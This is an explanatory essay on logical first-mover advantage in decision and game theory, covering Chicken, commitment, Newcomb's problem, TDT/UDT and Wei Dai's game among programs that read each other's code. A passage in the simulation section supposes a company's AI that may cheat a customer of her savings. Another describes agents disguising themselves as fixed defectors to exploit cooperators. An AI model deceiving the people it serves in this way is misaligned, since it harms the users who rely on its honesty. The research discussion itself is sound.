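# Logical first-mover advantage among agents that can read each other's source code

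## Games, commitment and programs that read each other

Logical first-mover advantage is the benefit an agent gets when another agent takes its decision as given. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. In most games, one player acts first in time, and the other sees the act and responds. But if one agent can predict what another will do and then choose its reply, the predicted agent has in effect moved first, even if it acts an hour later. The predicted agent is then called *logically first*, because the other agent took its decision as given.

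The question arose on internet forums around 2009, among people designing decision theories for programs that might know each other's source code. Later discussion has drawn on older economic work about commitment and on papers about games between programs. The disagreements are easiest to see in one small game.

### Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each must choose between Swerve and Straight. Each wants to go Straight while the other Swerves. If both go Straight, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. The table gives the payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each driver. The row driver's payoff comes first.

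| | Column driver Swerves | Column driver goes Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver Swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row driver goes Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The best response to Swerve is Straight, which gives 4 instead of 3, and the best response to Straight is Swerve, which gives 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither driver would gain by switching alone. In each, one driver goes straight and gets 4 while the other swerves and gets 1. The payoffs favour neither equilibrium, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Deciding which to play in such a case is called the problem of equilibrium selection.

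In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. This is the natural one to expect when neither can see the other and nothing tells them apart. Suppose the other driver goes Straight with probability *p*. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*, and going Straight has one of 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p*. A driver is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens when *p* is 1/2. Each driver therefore goes Straight half the time and expects a payoff of 2, and they crash one time in four. Both would be better off if both Swerved and got 3, but each would then have a reason to go Straight.

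Now suppose one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. The other driver can Swerve and get 1 or go Straight and get 0, so they Swerve, and the driver without a wheel gets 4. Compared with the randomised equilibrium, this visible commitment doubles the committed driver's payoff and halves the other's.

A player can win without being clever, or even sane, if the opponent believes that the player's choice will not change. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a driver who will go straight no matter what, although a crash would be very bad for him. If the other driver knows this and wants the best available outcome, he has to swerve, so the game seems to reward the irrational player. The same chapter repeats a Cold War rumour that American and Soviet intelligence each leaked stories that their own leaders were mentally unfit, so that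 the other side would believe in a retaliation that nobody had a reason to carry out.

### Leaders, followers and the power to bind oneself

Economists modeled this advantage long before anyone applied it to software. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg described two firms that sell the same good, a leader that sets its output first and a follower that sets its output second. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the leader instead fixes its output at 6 and the follower sees this, the follower's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, the leader earns 18, and the follower earns 9.

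Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would rather cut its own output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower who expected that cut would produce more than 3, and the leader would lose its gain. The leader therefore benefits only if it cannot reverse its choice. In this literature, *commitment* means a restriction on one's own later choices that holds even when breaking it would be advantageous. In Chicken, a driver who goes Straight has no reason to switch, since Straight is the best response to an opponent who Swerves.

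The general point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher is useless, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so his refusal is sincere, and a seller who sees the bet can only take the offer or leave it. Schelling noted that this may not work in practice, since the seller might, for instance, pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

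To set aside these practical problems, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's limits, bargaining comes down to making the first firm offer. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter, and that the oath binds from the moment of signing although the other party learns of it only on delivery. Both may then sign before either letter arrives, which binds them to incompatible positions and prevents a sale. Schelling also saw that a party known to be unreachable by message may have an advantage, since news of the other's commitment cannot deter someone who will never receive it. Both the stalemate and the advantage of being unreachable have close counterparts among programs.

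### What the follower has to know

Schelling's buyer gains nothing from a bet that the seller doesn't know about. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) concludes that even slight noise in the follower's view of the leader's move eliminates the leader's advantage. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example and shows why. The leader and the follower each choose S or C, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

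| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader plays C, because C gives it a higher payoff than S whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to C is also C, so both get 4. If the leader can visibly commit to S, the follower's best response is S, and the leader gets 5.

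Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's move that is right 99 times in 100. A follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C without changing the follower's move and collect 6, so the follower's certainty was misplaced. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both play C, as they would if the leader could not commit.

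Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this depends on ruling out randomised choices. When the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to Stackelberg's. In that equilibrium of Turocy's example, the leader plays S with probability 0.99 and has an expected payoff of about 4.99, compared with 5 under perfect observation. A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used four versions of a similar game with signals of varying quality and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

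According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even a small amount to look at the leader's action, then in many standard games the payoffs are the same as if the action were hidden, though commitment regains its value once players make occasional mistakes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain that in both this result and the noise result, the follower is already certain what the leader will do and so learns nothing by looking. They think such certainty is unlikely outside a model, which seems right for firms and people.

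A leader benefits when a different choice would have brought a different reply. A follower that has already decided what the leader will do, and ignores evidence to the contrary, replies the same way regardless. In Chicken, if the second driver sees only an imperfect signal of the first driver's move, moving first in time no longer decides who wins. There is one equilibrium in which the first driver goes Straight and the second always Swerves, and another in which the first driver Swerves because the second will go Straight whatever the signal shows.

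### When it is better to go second

Going first can be a disadvantage. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If both players choose at once and each picks every throw with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and each has an expected score of 0. A player who must show a throw first loses every time, because the other player can respond with the throw that beats it, such as Paper against Rock.

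The leader in rock-paper-scissors loses because the follower sees the throw itself. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, found that a leader who commits to a randomised strategy, with the follower seeing only the odds, does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to equal odds still expects 0. The same distinction applies to programs, since an opponent can work out the output of a program that uses no randomness but not the result of a coin toss it cannot see.

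Players may find it hard to agree on who leads and who follows. In the abstract of a talk on a simple economic model, von Stengel suggested that this is because either both players want to move first or both want to move second. For example, both drivers in Chicken want to move first, and both players in rock-paper-scissors want to move second.

### Players that are programs

Ordinary game theory assumes that each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on indefinitely. It does not assume that a player can predict the other's choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that even the standard claim that players will reach a game's only equilibrium seems to need the further assumption that each can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its end point.

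In an open-source game, that further assumption holds literally. Each player is a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. It can run the other program to see its output, or try to prove from the code what the output will be. Prediction replaces observation, so a program can respond to a choice the other has not yet made.

The simplest entrant in open-source Chicken is a program that goes Straight against every opponent. A second program that reads it and maximizes its own payoff will Swerve and get 1. The result is the same whether they act simultaneously or the second acts a day earlier. The first program's code is a credible commitment, like a driver removing the steering wheel, because the second program can read the code instead of relying on a promise.

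The ultimatum game shows even more plainly that the logical order of moves can differ from their order in time. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder then accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. In the usual analysis, the proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts, since $1 is better than nothing. But Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* considers a proposer that simulates the responder and sees that it rejects any offer below $5. This proposer should offer $5. The responder acts last, but the proposer takes the responder's rule for accepting offers as given, so the responder is logically first and gets $5 instead of $1.

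If both programs try to respond by running each other to see what the other will do, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes. Programs can avoid this loop. Arbital describes programs that search for proofs about each other and do halt, and papers on *program equilibrium* study pairs of programs such that neither designer would gain by submitting a different one. Two designers resemble Schelling's letter writers if each submits a program that always goes Straight before learning what the other has submitted. Later authors called the pressure to do this a *commitment race*.

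### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Philosophers have long studied how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known form of the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A Predictor with an excellent record sets out a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor put the million in box B if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The contents can no longer change. The Predictor moved before the chooser, but its move depended on its prediction of what the chooser would do.

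Causal decision theory (CDT), the current standard among academic philosophers, tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best. The agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of Σ U(*o*) · P(*o* | do(*a*)), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U is how good each one is, and "do" means that the agent imagines setting the act and changes only what the act causes. In Newcomb's problem, the act does not affect what is in box B. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. So a CDT agent takes both boxes and, against a good Predictor, leaves with $1,000. CDT's defenders reply that the Predictor has merely chosen to reward irrational people. CDT gives a similar answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two prisoners get −1 each if both stay silent and −5 each if both confess, while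 a lone confessor gets 0 and the silent partner −8. Confessing gives a better result whatever the other prisoner does, so a CDT agent confesses even when the other is an exact copy of itself, and both end up with −5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed timeless decision theory (TDT). *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) keeps the causal diagrams of CDT but adds the outputs of abstract computations to them. A TDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of its own decision computation wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor's forecast depends on the same output as the agent's act, so the agent compares taking one box with the million there to taking two boxes with the million missing, and takes one. Against its copy, it compares both staying silent with both confessing, and stays silent for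 −1. TDT does not treat every correlation this way. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, but the gene does not depend on the decision, so a TDT agent chews. He also argued that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. At least in Newcomb's problem, it would do so because an irrevocable resolution to take one box, made before the Predictor looks, causes the million to be there.

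Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes further than TDT in how it handles observations. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asked what follows if a decision program returns one output instead of another on a given input. Every program that calls it receives that output, and anything logically equivalent to it returns the same one, including the Predictor's model and the copied prisoner. UDT therefore takes one box and stays silent, as TDT does. The difference appears in counterfactual mugging, where a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent, who has $100, to hand the money over. On tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and considers only the world it is in will refuse. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay can expect $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for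 one that would refuse, provided that the prediction is reliable. A UDT agent pays because it follows the policy, meaning the rule from observations to acts, that looked best before it observed anything.

Dai pointed out a gap in his own proposal. To choose an output, the agent has to know what follows from it, but no real agent knows everything that its existing knowledge implies. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that an agent's existing knowledge settles but that it has not yet computed. For example, the definition of pi determines its millionth decimal digit, yet a person who has not done the calculation might reasonably give each possible digit a one in ten chance. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assigns certainty to whatever follows from what is certain. Dai used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the missing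 probabilities by some unspecified means, and called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem.

A program that has just opened another program's source code faces the same uncertainty. The code and its input determine what the other program will do, but working that out may take many steps, and the program reading the code may have to act before it finishes. It can stop early and choose based on a guess, or it can keep computing and perhaps discover that the other program stopped long ago and chose Straight.

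## Why cooperation between timeless agents depends on who goes first

A TDT or UDT agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy cooperates (stays silent) rather than defecting (confessing). The argument for cooperating with an exact copy is short, but when two different agents predict each other well, it depends on which of them takes the other's decision as given, and TDT has no rule for settling that.

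### The regress of conditional cooperation

An agent does better by defecting against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, so it has a reason to cooperate only when the opponent's choice depends on its own. In a 2009 post about problems that TDT could not solve, Yudkowsky showed that this leads to an infinite regress. Suppose agents A and B can predict each other. A will cooperate only if B would cooperate when A cooperates and defect when A defects, and B sets the same condition for A. To find out whether B meets the condition, A has to predict how B will respond to A's choice. But B's response depends on how B expects A to respond to B's choice, and so on, so neither agent has a settled fact about the other to start from.

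If A and B face the same problem with the same knowledge and run the same algorithm, symmetry ends the regress. A doesn't need to trace B's predictions, because B will choose whatever A chooses. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both agents prefer cooperation. The same reasoning would lead two copies in Chicken to Swerve and get 3 each, since their only other possible outcome is a crash.

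One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that if agents may reason from symmetry, nobody needs TDT to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone replied that an agent's decision theory must allow it to act on a proof from symmetry, which TDT does and CDT does not. A CDT agent might prove that its copy will choose as it does, but it still holds the copy's act fixed when it compares its options. Another commenter pointed out that two agents with the same strategy can act differently if the strategy involves chance, so the symmetry argument covers only agents that do not randomise.

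None of this helps when the agents have different options, payoffs or programs, because A can no longer infer B's choice from its own. Yudkowsky wrote that TDT works only if the other agent's decision is a function of the TDT agent's choice alone. This is true of Newcomb's Predictor and of the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle about a traveller dying of thirst in the desert. The driver is an expert at reading faces and will take the traveller to town only if the traveller really is going to pay $100 on arrival. A selfish CDT agent would have no reason to pay once it was safe, so the driver leaves it to die, whereas a TDT agent would pay and is therefore rescued. But if B's decision depends on *how* A's decision depends on B's, then B is responding to A's whole rule for choosing, and A to B's. Yudkowsky did not know how to resolve this regress, except where he could predict symmetry.

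The difficulty comes from how TDT evaluates an act. Yudkowsky (2009) explained in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the agent recalculates only what depends on its own output. If B's choice depends on A's output, A is logically first and recalculates B's choice for each of its own options. Otherwise, A holds B's choice fixed. TDT's causal diagrams do not allow loops, so they cannot show each choice depending on the other, and whoever draws the diagram has to decide which way the arrow points. The same post lists the logical ordering of moves among the open problems for both TDT and UDT, along with how to choose a conditional strategy in response to another conditional strategy.

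With more than two agents, the result can depend on who makes the first offer. The economist Robin Hanson had given Yudkowsky the example of selfish agents who divide a pie by majority vote. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post worked out a version with three agents. A offers B an even split, which leaves C with nothing. C can then offer B 55 percent and keep 45. After that, A can offer C half, B can offer A 55 percent, and C can repeat its earlier offer. Both members of each new majority gain, so no division is stable. If the agents vote on the first offer that anyone makes, the proposer and one partner share the whole pie. The commenter thought this was an improper way to decide.

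Another participant thought the regress was the easy part, because programs can be written to avoid it. On this view, asymmetric games are hard because the agents have to agree on how to divide the gains, and any division that both accepted as fair would solve the problem. Agreeing on a division does seem to be the remaining difficulty, but selfish agents that can each hope to go first have little reason to accept the same one.

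### Wei Dai's game with three programs

In August 2009 Wei Dai described a game in which he thought TDT clearly lost and CDT clearly won. The host is Omega, the usual name in these discussions for an honest and highly reliable predictor. Omega has created two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so neither cares whether the other succeeds. A designer who knows how these two work submits a third AI, and the first two read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either which opponent it has. The row player's payoff comes first.

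| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Player defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Yudkowsky's general rule for a TDT agent in this game was to cooperate if and only if doing so makes the opponent's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p* if the agent cooperates and *r* if the agent defects. With Dai's numbers, cooperating has an expected payoff of 5*p*, and defecting has one of 6*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + 5*r*. The agent should therefore cooperate when *p* − *r* is greater than 0.2. A CDT agent treats the opponent's choice as fixed, which makes *p* and *r* equal, so it always defects.

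If the designer submits a CDT agent, a fixed AI that Omega picks has an even chance of facing the other fixed AI, which will make the same choice, and an even chance of facing the CDT agent, which will defect. Its expected payoff is 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so both fixed AIs cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6 whenever it plays. If the designer instead submits a TDT agent, all three cooperate and the submitted agent gets 5. A designer who wants the highest payoff for the submitted AI should therefore choose CDT, and Dai pointed out that this holds whether the designer personally follows CDT or TDT.

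The CDT agent wins because the fixed AIs take its defection as given and choose their best response to it. This leaves them with an average of 2.5 when they play, instead of the 5 they would get with a third TDT agent.

If a TDT agent has a probability *q* of facing an opponent that defects regardless, cooperating gives it an expected 5(1 − *q*) and defecting gives it 1. It therefore cooperates as long as 5(1 − *q*) > 1, which means *q* < 0.8. In a population of 100 where everyone plays everyone else without knowing which type they face, 21 TDT agents would cooperate even if the other 79 defected. A defector facing the same mix of opponents expects 6(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 6 − 5*q*, which is 1 more than a cooperator expects for any *q* below 0.8. Above 0.8, the TDT agents also defect and everyone gets 1.

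All of this holds only if the players don't know whom they are facing. A TDT agent that knew its opponent was a CDT agent would defect, so the submitted CDT agent would get 1 instead of 6. In Dai's game, the fixed AIs can read the third program but can't act on what they read without also hurting each other.

### Threats against the designer

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the fixed AIs decided to defect whenever they saw a CDT agent. This would give the designer a reason to submit a TDT agent instead. In the table below, the first number is the submitted AI's payoff when it plays, and the second is a fixed AI's average payoff when it plays.

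| | Fixed AIs tolerate a CDT agent | Fixed AIs defect if they see a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer submits CDT** | 6, 2.5 | 1, 1 |
| **Designer submits TDT** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Dai replied that there were then at least two equilibria, and asked how to select between them. In one, the designer submits a CDT agent and the fixed AIs tolerate it. In the other, the fixed AIs would defect against a CDT agent, so the designer submits a TDT agent. Standard game theory selects the first because of the order of events. The fixed AIs act after reading the submitted code, when defecting would lower their payoff by 1.5 on average, so the designer need not believe the threat. But the designer also knows how the fixed AIs work, and if their programs already contain the threat, the designer's best response is to submit a TDT agent. Both sides respond to what they know of the other's program, and the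 order in time doesn't settle which has to give way. Yudkowsky called this the open problem of who acts first in timeless negotiations.

A threat can work only on someone who takes it into account. A participant called cousin_it asked what would happen if evolution or chance produced the CDT agent, and imagined two parallel universes full of TDT agents. In one, a child called Alice runs TDT like everyone else. In the other, a child called Bob is born with a mutation that makes him use CDT. Both play many Prisoner's Dilemmas in which nobody knows the opponent's type. With Dai's payoffs, Alice gets 5 a game and Bob gets 6. The neighbours gain nothing by threatening to defect against mutants, since no one chose to make Bob a mutant.

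Cousin_it asked what would keep the number of Bobs small. If agents with higher payoffs have more children, the payoffs don't limit the number of defectors until they make up 80 percent of the population, because a defector always gets 1 more than a cooperator. Bobs do well only because they are rare. As their share *q* grows to 80 percent, the population's average payoff, 5 − 4*q*, falls from 5 to 1.8. It then drops to 1 when the remaining TDT agents give up cooperating.

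Dai tried to remove the threat by having Omega build the two TDT agents after the designer had finished. Omega writes the third AI's code into their starting assumptions but doesn't tell them that a designer exists. Yudkowsky answered that they might infer the designer's existence, because a program that always defects is evidence that someone chose to submit it. In his view, the designer made the real decision to defect.

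In a further version, the designer also plays. The fixed AIs get a copy of the player's source code and move first in time, and the player learns their move before choosing. A CDT player will defect, since its choice can no longer affect theirs. The fixed AIs know this and cooperate. Dai argued that a player who ran TDT would therefore want to rewrite itself to run CDT before the game. The fixed AIs could try to prevent this by threatening to defect if it did, and the player could resolve to rewrite itself anyway. Dai then asked who would win. If one side moves first logically, that side wins, but in this game everyone seemed to him to move at the same logical time.

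### The piece of cardboard

Yudkowsky replied that a TDT agent should never need to rewrite itself this way, because any reason to become a CDT agent and then defect would also be a reason simply to defect. The threat to punish rewriting is then just a threat to defect if the player defects, so the two sides face the same problem as before.

Yudkowsky compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. A population of TDT agents may keep cooperating even if each of them has some chance of facing the cardboard, as long as that chance is low enough. The cardboard then gets a payoff of 6, but this doesn't make it more rational than the agents it beats. Yudkowsky saw that he had to be careful with this argument, because a piece of cardboard marked "only take box B" does better on Newcomb's problem than a CDT agent, and he was not willing to dismiss that result as luck. So he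 asked who writes on the cardboard and why they write what they do.

If nobody wrote it, the cardboard does go logically first, because nothing about the other players influenced what is on it. It also can't adapt to any other situation. A genuine CDT agent goes first too, with a similar drawback, since it loses on Newcomb's problem. Dai's designer, however, picks CDT *because* the fixed AIs will respond by cooperating, which is the kind of reasoning about other agents' responses that TDT recommends. The designer's choice depends on a prediction of the fixed AIs, so the designer can't just declare that it came before their decision. In Yudkowsky's view, Dai was assuming what he needed to prove.

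This is a good reply to the claim that the CDT agent must be logically first, but it does not establish that the fixed AIs are first instead. Yudkowsky conceded that if some agents could go logically first, a small group of them might defect whatever the large group did, knowing that the large group would cooperate anyway. He wrote that the key assumption was the ability to go logically first, and that the real issue was that his theory was incomplete about logical ordering. Dai agreed that this was a large part of the problem but doubted that solving it would explain everything. He also pointed out that a CDT agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to avoid losing, and asked whether it was better to win or to have a theory that never recommends replacing itself.

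### Looking like an agent that was already fixed

Dai gave another reason why a TDT player might rewrite itself instead of just defecting. The fixed AIs see the player's code only after the change, so a TDT agent that has become a CDT agent looks the same as one that always was. If everyone knows that Omega mostly picks CDT agents for this game, a threat to punish CDT agents is not very believable, because the fixed AIs would usually be punishing players who never had a choice.

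Another participant answered that the others could still suspect the disguise. The more agents adopt it, the less reason anyone has to treat an apparent CDT agent as genuine. The agents would therefore have to decide among themselves which of them get to look like first movers, since only a limited number can.

Dai's payoffs give a rough limit on how many TDT agents can hide among genuine CDT agents. Suppose that the fixed AIs tolerate CDT agents and therefore always meet an apparent one as the third player, and that a share *d* of these are TDT agents in disguise. The fixed AIs average 2.5. If they instead have a known policy of defecting whenever they see a CDT agent, the genuine ones still turn up and the fixed AIs get 1 in those games. The TDT agents drop the disguise, and the fixed AIs get 5 in games with them. Their average becomes 1(1 − *d*) + 5*d* = 1 + 4*d*, which is more than 2.5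 when *d* is above 0.375. The fixed AIs therefore do better by punishing all apparent CDT agents if more than three in eight are in disguise. This calculation assumes that the disguised agents take the policy as given, which puts the fixed AIs logically first.

Yudkowsky had made a related point about group size. Suppose that a share *g* of the population all reason alike and that everyone else will cooperate regardless. If the group cooperates, its members get 5. If it defects, they get 6(1 − *g*) + 1*g* = 6 − 5*g*, so defecting pays more when the group is less than a fifth of the population. But if the population consists of ten such groups and each reasons this way, they all defect and everyone gets 1, because groups that follow the same argument are in effect one large group. He also thought that an agent could not escape a large group by deliberately adding randomness to its decision,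 since the others would have the same motive and try the same thing.

This limits the lesson a designer can draw from Dai's game. Defecting brings 6 if the designer's reasons are unusual, but if every designer submits a CDT agent for the reason Dai gave, there are no TDT agents left to exploit. In the game as stated, Omega put the two fixed AIs there, but Yudkowsky asked how they had come to be there at all if submitting a CDT agent was always sensible.

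### Whether the game is a fair test

Yudkowsky's first response to Dai had been that his claims about TDT did not cover the game. He had claimed that a TDT agent would have no reason to replace itself on problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes and not on the algorithm behind it. In Dai's game, the payoff does depend on the algorithm, because the fixed AIs respond to how the submitted AI's decision depends on theirs. A CDT agent that defects gets 6, while a TDT agent that defects gets 1, because the fixed AIs run the same algorithm and defect with it.

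He returned to the problem in 2016 with a larger example, which he credited to Dai. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* describes a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas among 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent. LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family of decision theories that includes TDT and UDT. The LDT agents cooperate because if they defected, they would also be defecting against each other. The CDT agent defects against all of them. With the payoffs from the three-program game, each LDT agent would average about 4.95 and the CDT agent would get 6.

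The page gives two arguments against counting the CDT agent's success in the tournament as a point for CDT. The first imagines an agent called LDT-Prime, which runs a slightly different logical algorithm and does not see its choices as tied to those of the others. It would do as well as the CDT agent in the tournament and better on Newcomb's problem, so the advantage comes from running a different algorithm from the others, not from CDT. The second argument is that the test is unfair. Suppose an LDT agent and a CDT agent each find a $20 bill, and two days earlier Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output was to pick it up. The LDT agent leaves the bill. The CDT agent takes it and thinks both had the same opportunity, although only the LDT agent's choice was connected to the bombing. An LDT agent facing 98 others that will mirror its choice can likewise object that the test is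 unfair.

Even so, Arbital concedes that the orphanage case, taken at face value, seems enough to refute the general claim that LDT agents do best on a strictly wider class of fair problems than CDT agents do. It also grants that the tournament looks like a natural situation in which a CDT agent could come out ahead. Calling the test unfair is a reasonable defence of TDT as a theory, but it does little to help a designer who has to submit an agent and would rather get 6 than 5. Dai's example proves that such a designer should not always submit a TDT agent, but the proof requires fixed cooperators who can't identify their opponent and don't punish the choice of program. TDT does not settle whether agents running it would punish that choice.

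Choosing a whole policy instead of a single act does not close the gap for UDT. Later formalisations of UDT mostly cover games in which all the players want the same outcome and only need to coordinate. These include Newcomb's problem but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player's best outcome is the other's worst. In the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, its author describes the post as an attempt to separate the problems decision theory can handle from those it can't, and sees no viable approach to game theory in general. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats the remaining difficulty as one of equilibrium selection, since nobody has explained how two UDT agents would predict or trust each other. It adds that a UDT agent is "going in blind" and is less able to work out which equilibrium it is in.

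## What it means to move logically first

Yudkowsky's question about threats persuaded Dai that backward induction, or reasoning back from the last move in time, doesn't work for agents that predict each other. He needed a way to order decisions other than by time, and between 2009 and 2018 he and others suggested several. In all of them, a program that always goes Straight comes before an opponent that reads it and responds, but they differ when both programs can reason about each other.

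### Simulation

Dai suggested that the order depends on who can simulate whom. Suppose A has trustworthy information about B's source code, and either enough computing power to run it or enough skill to analyse it by reliable shortcuts, while B can neither run nor analyse A's code. Then B is logically first, so B can treat A's choice as conditional on B's own, whereas A has to take B's choice as given.

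In Chicken, B therefore goes Straight and gets 4, while A Swerves and gets 1, so the more capable program gets less. Yudkowsky objected that A can always use less computing power than it has. If A would lose three points by simulating B, it can leave B's code unread and go Straight. A central intuition behind his decision theory was that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should not harm a rational agent, so he distrusted a definition under which A's abilities would leave it worse off.

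Dai answered that B would have to trust A to have done this, because B can't simulate A to check. If B assumes that A did look, B goes Straight and crashes into an A that has gone Straight without looking. Also, if both run TDT, B may decide to think less whenever A does. It did seem to Dai that an agent has the advantage if it really lacks the computing power and its opponent knows this.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) provides a way to calculate who is right. It lets a player in an ordinary game pay a cost *c* to learn what the other will do, after which the player who paid plays the best response. The other player either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it. The payoffs in Chicken are as follows, where the row driver is the player who can simulate.

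| | Column driver Swerves | Column driver goes Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver Swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row driver goes Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row driver simulates** | 4 − *c*, 1 | 1 − *c*, 4 |

If *c* is negative, so that simulating adds to the row driver's payoff, simulating is the row driver's best option whatever the column driver does. The column driver goes Straight and gets 4. Kovařík and colleagues prove in general that such a subsidy turns the simulated player into a Stackelberg leader.

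They also prove that any equilibrium without randomisation in the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation is available, whether simulating is free or lowers the simulator's payoff. The row driver can therefore go Straight without simulating while the column driver Swerves. If simulating lowers the row driver's payoff by 0.1, there is another equilibrium in which the row driver simulates a quarter of the time and otherwise goes Straight, and the column driver goes Straight one time in ten. In this equilibrium, the expected payoff is 3.6 for the row driver and 1 for the column driver.

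So being able to simulate the other driver doesn't by itself make that driver the first mover. Yudkowsky was right that A can gain by not simulating B, but Dai was also right that this depends on what B expects. The equilibrium in which the column driver goes Straight also remains, and the drivers can't tell from the game alone which equilibrium they are in.

Following can also be worthwhile. In the same paper's main example, a customer, Alice, is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company split a profit of $50,000. If it isn't, the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, she expects the AI to cheat her, so she walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which it is honest 93 percent of the time and she simulates it five times in six. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company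 gains $25,000. Both sides benefit from the AI being predictable, whereas in Chicken the simulated driver gains at the simulator's expense.

These results assume that a simulator always plays its best response to the move it predicts, but Dai's definition doesn't guarantee this. A program might simulate B, find that B goes Straight, and go Straight anyway. B would then have moved first but gained nothing from it.

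### Dependence

Yudkowsky thought computing power was a distraction, because a TDT agent needs very little of it on a simple problem whose structure is already laid out. In his view, the agents are competing over that structure, meaning which decision responds to which. B is logically first if A's decision would change with B's, but B's would stay the same whatever A did. A program that always goes Straight is first against any program that responds to it, however much computing power either has. If both programs always go Straight, neither responds to the other, so neither is first and they crash.

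An agent can also respond to a rule instead of an act. In rock-paper-scissors, it seems natural to say that a player who can predict the opponent's throw goes second, because the player's act comes after the opponent's. Yudkowsky described the same player as going first, by settling on a rule such as "Rock if you play Scissors" and then predicting the throw. The rule comes before the opponent's act, like the responder's rule for accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

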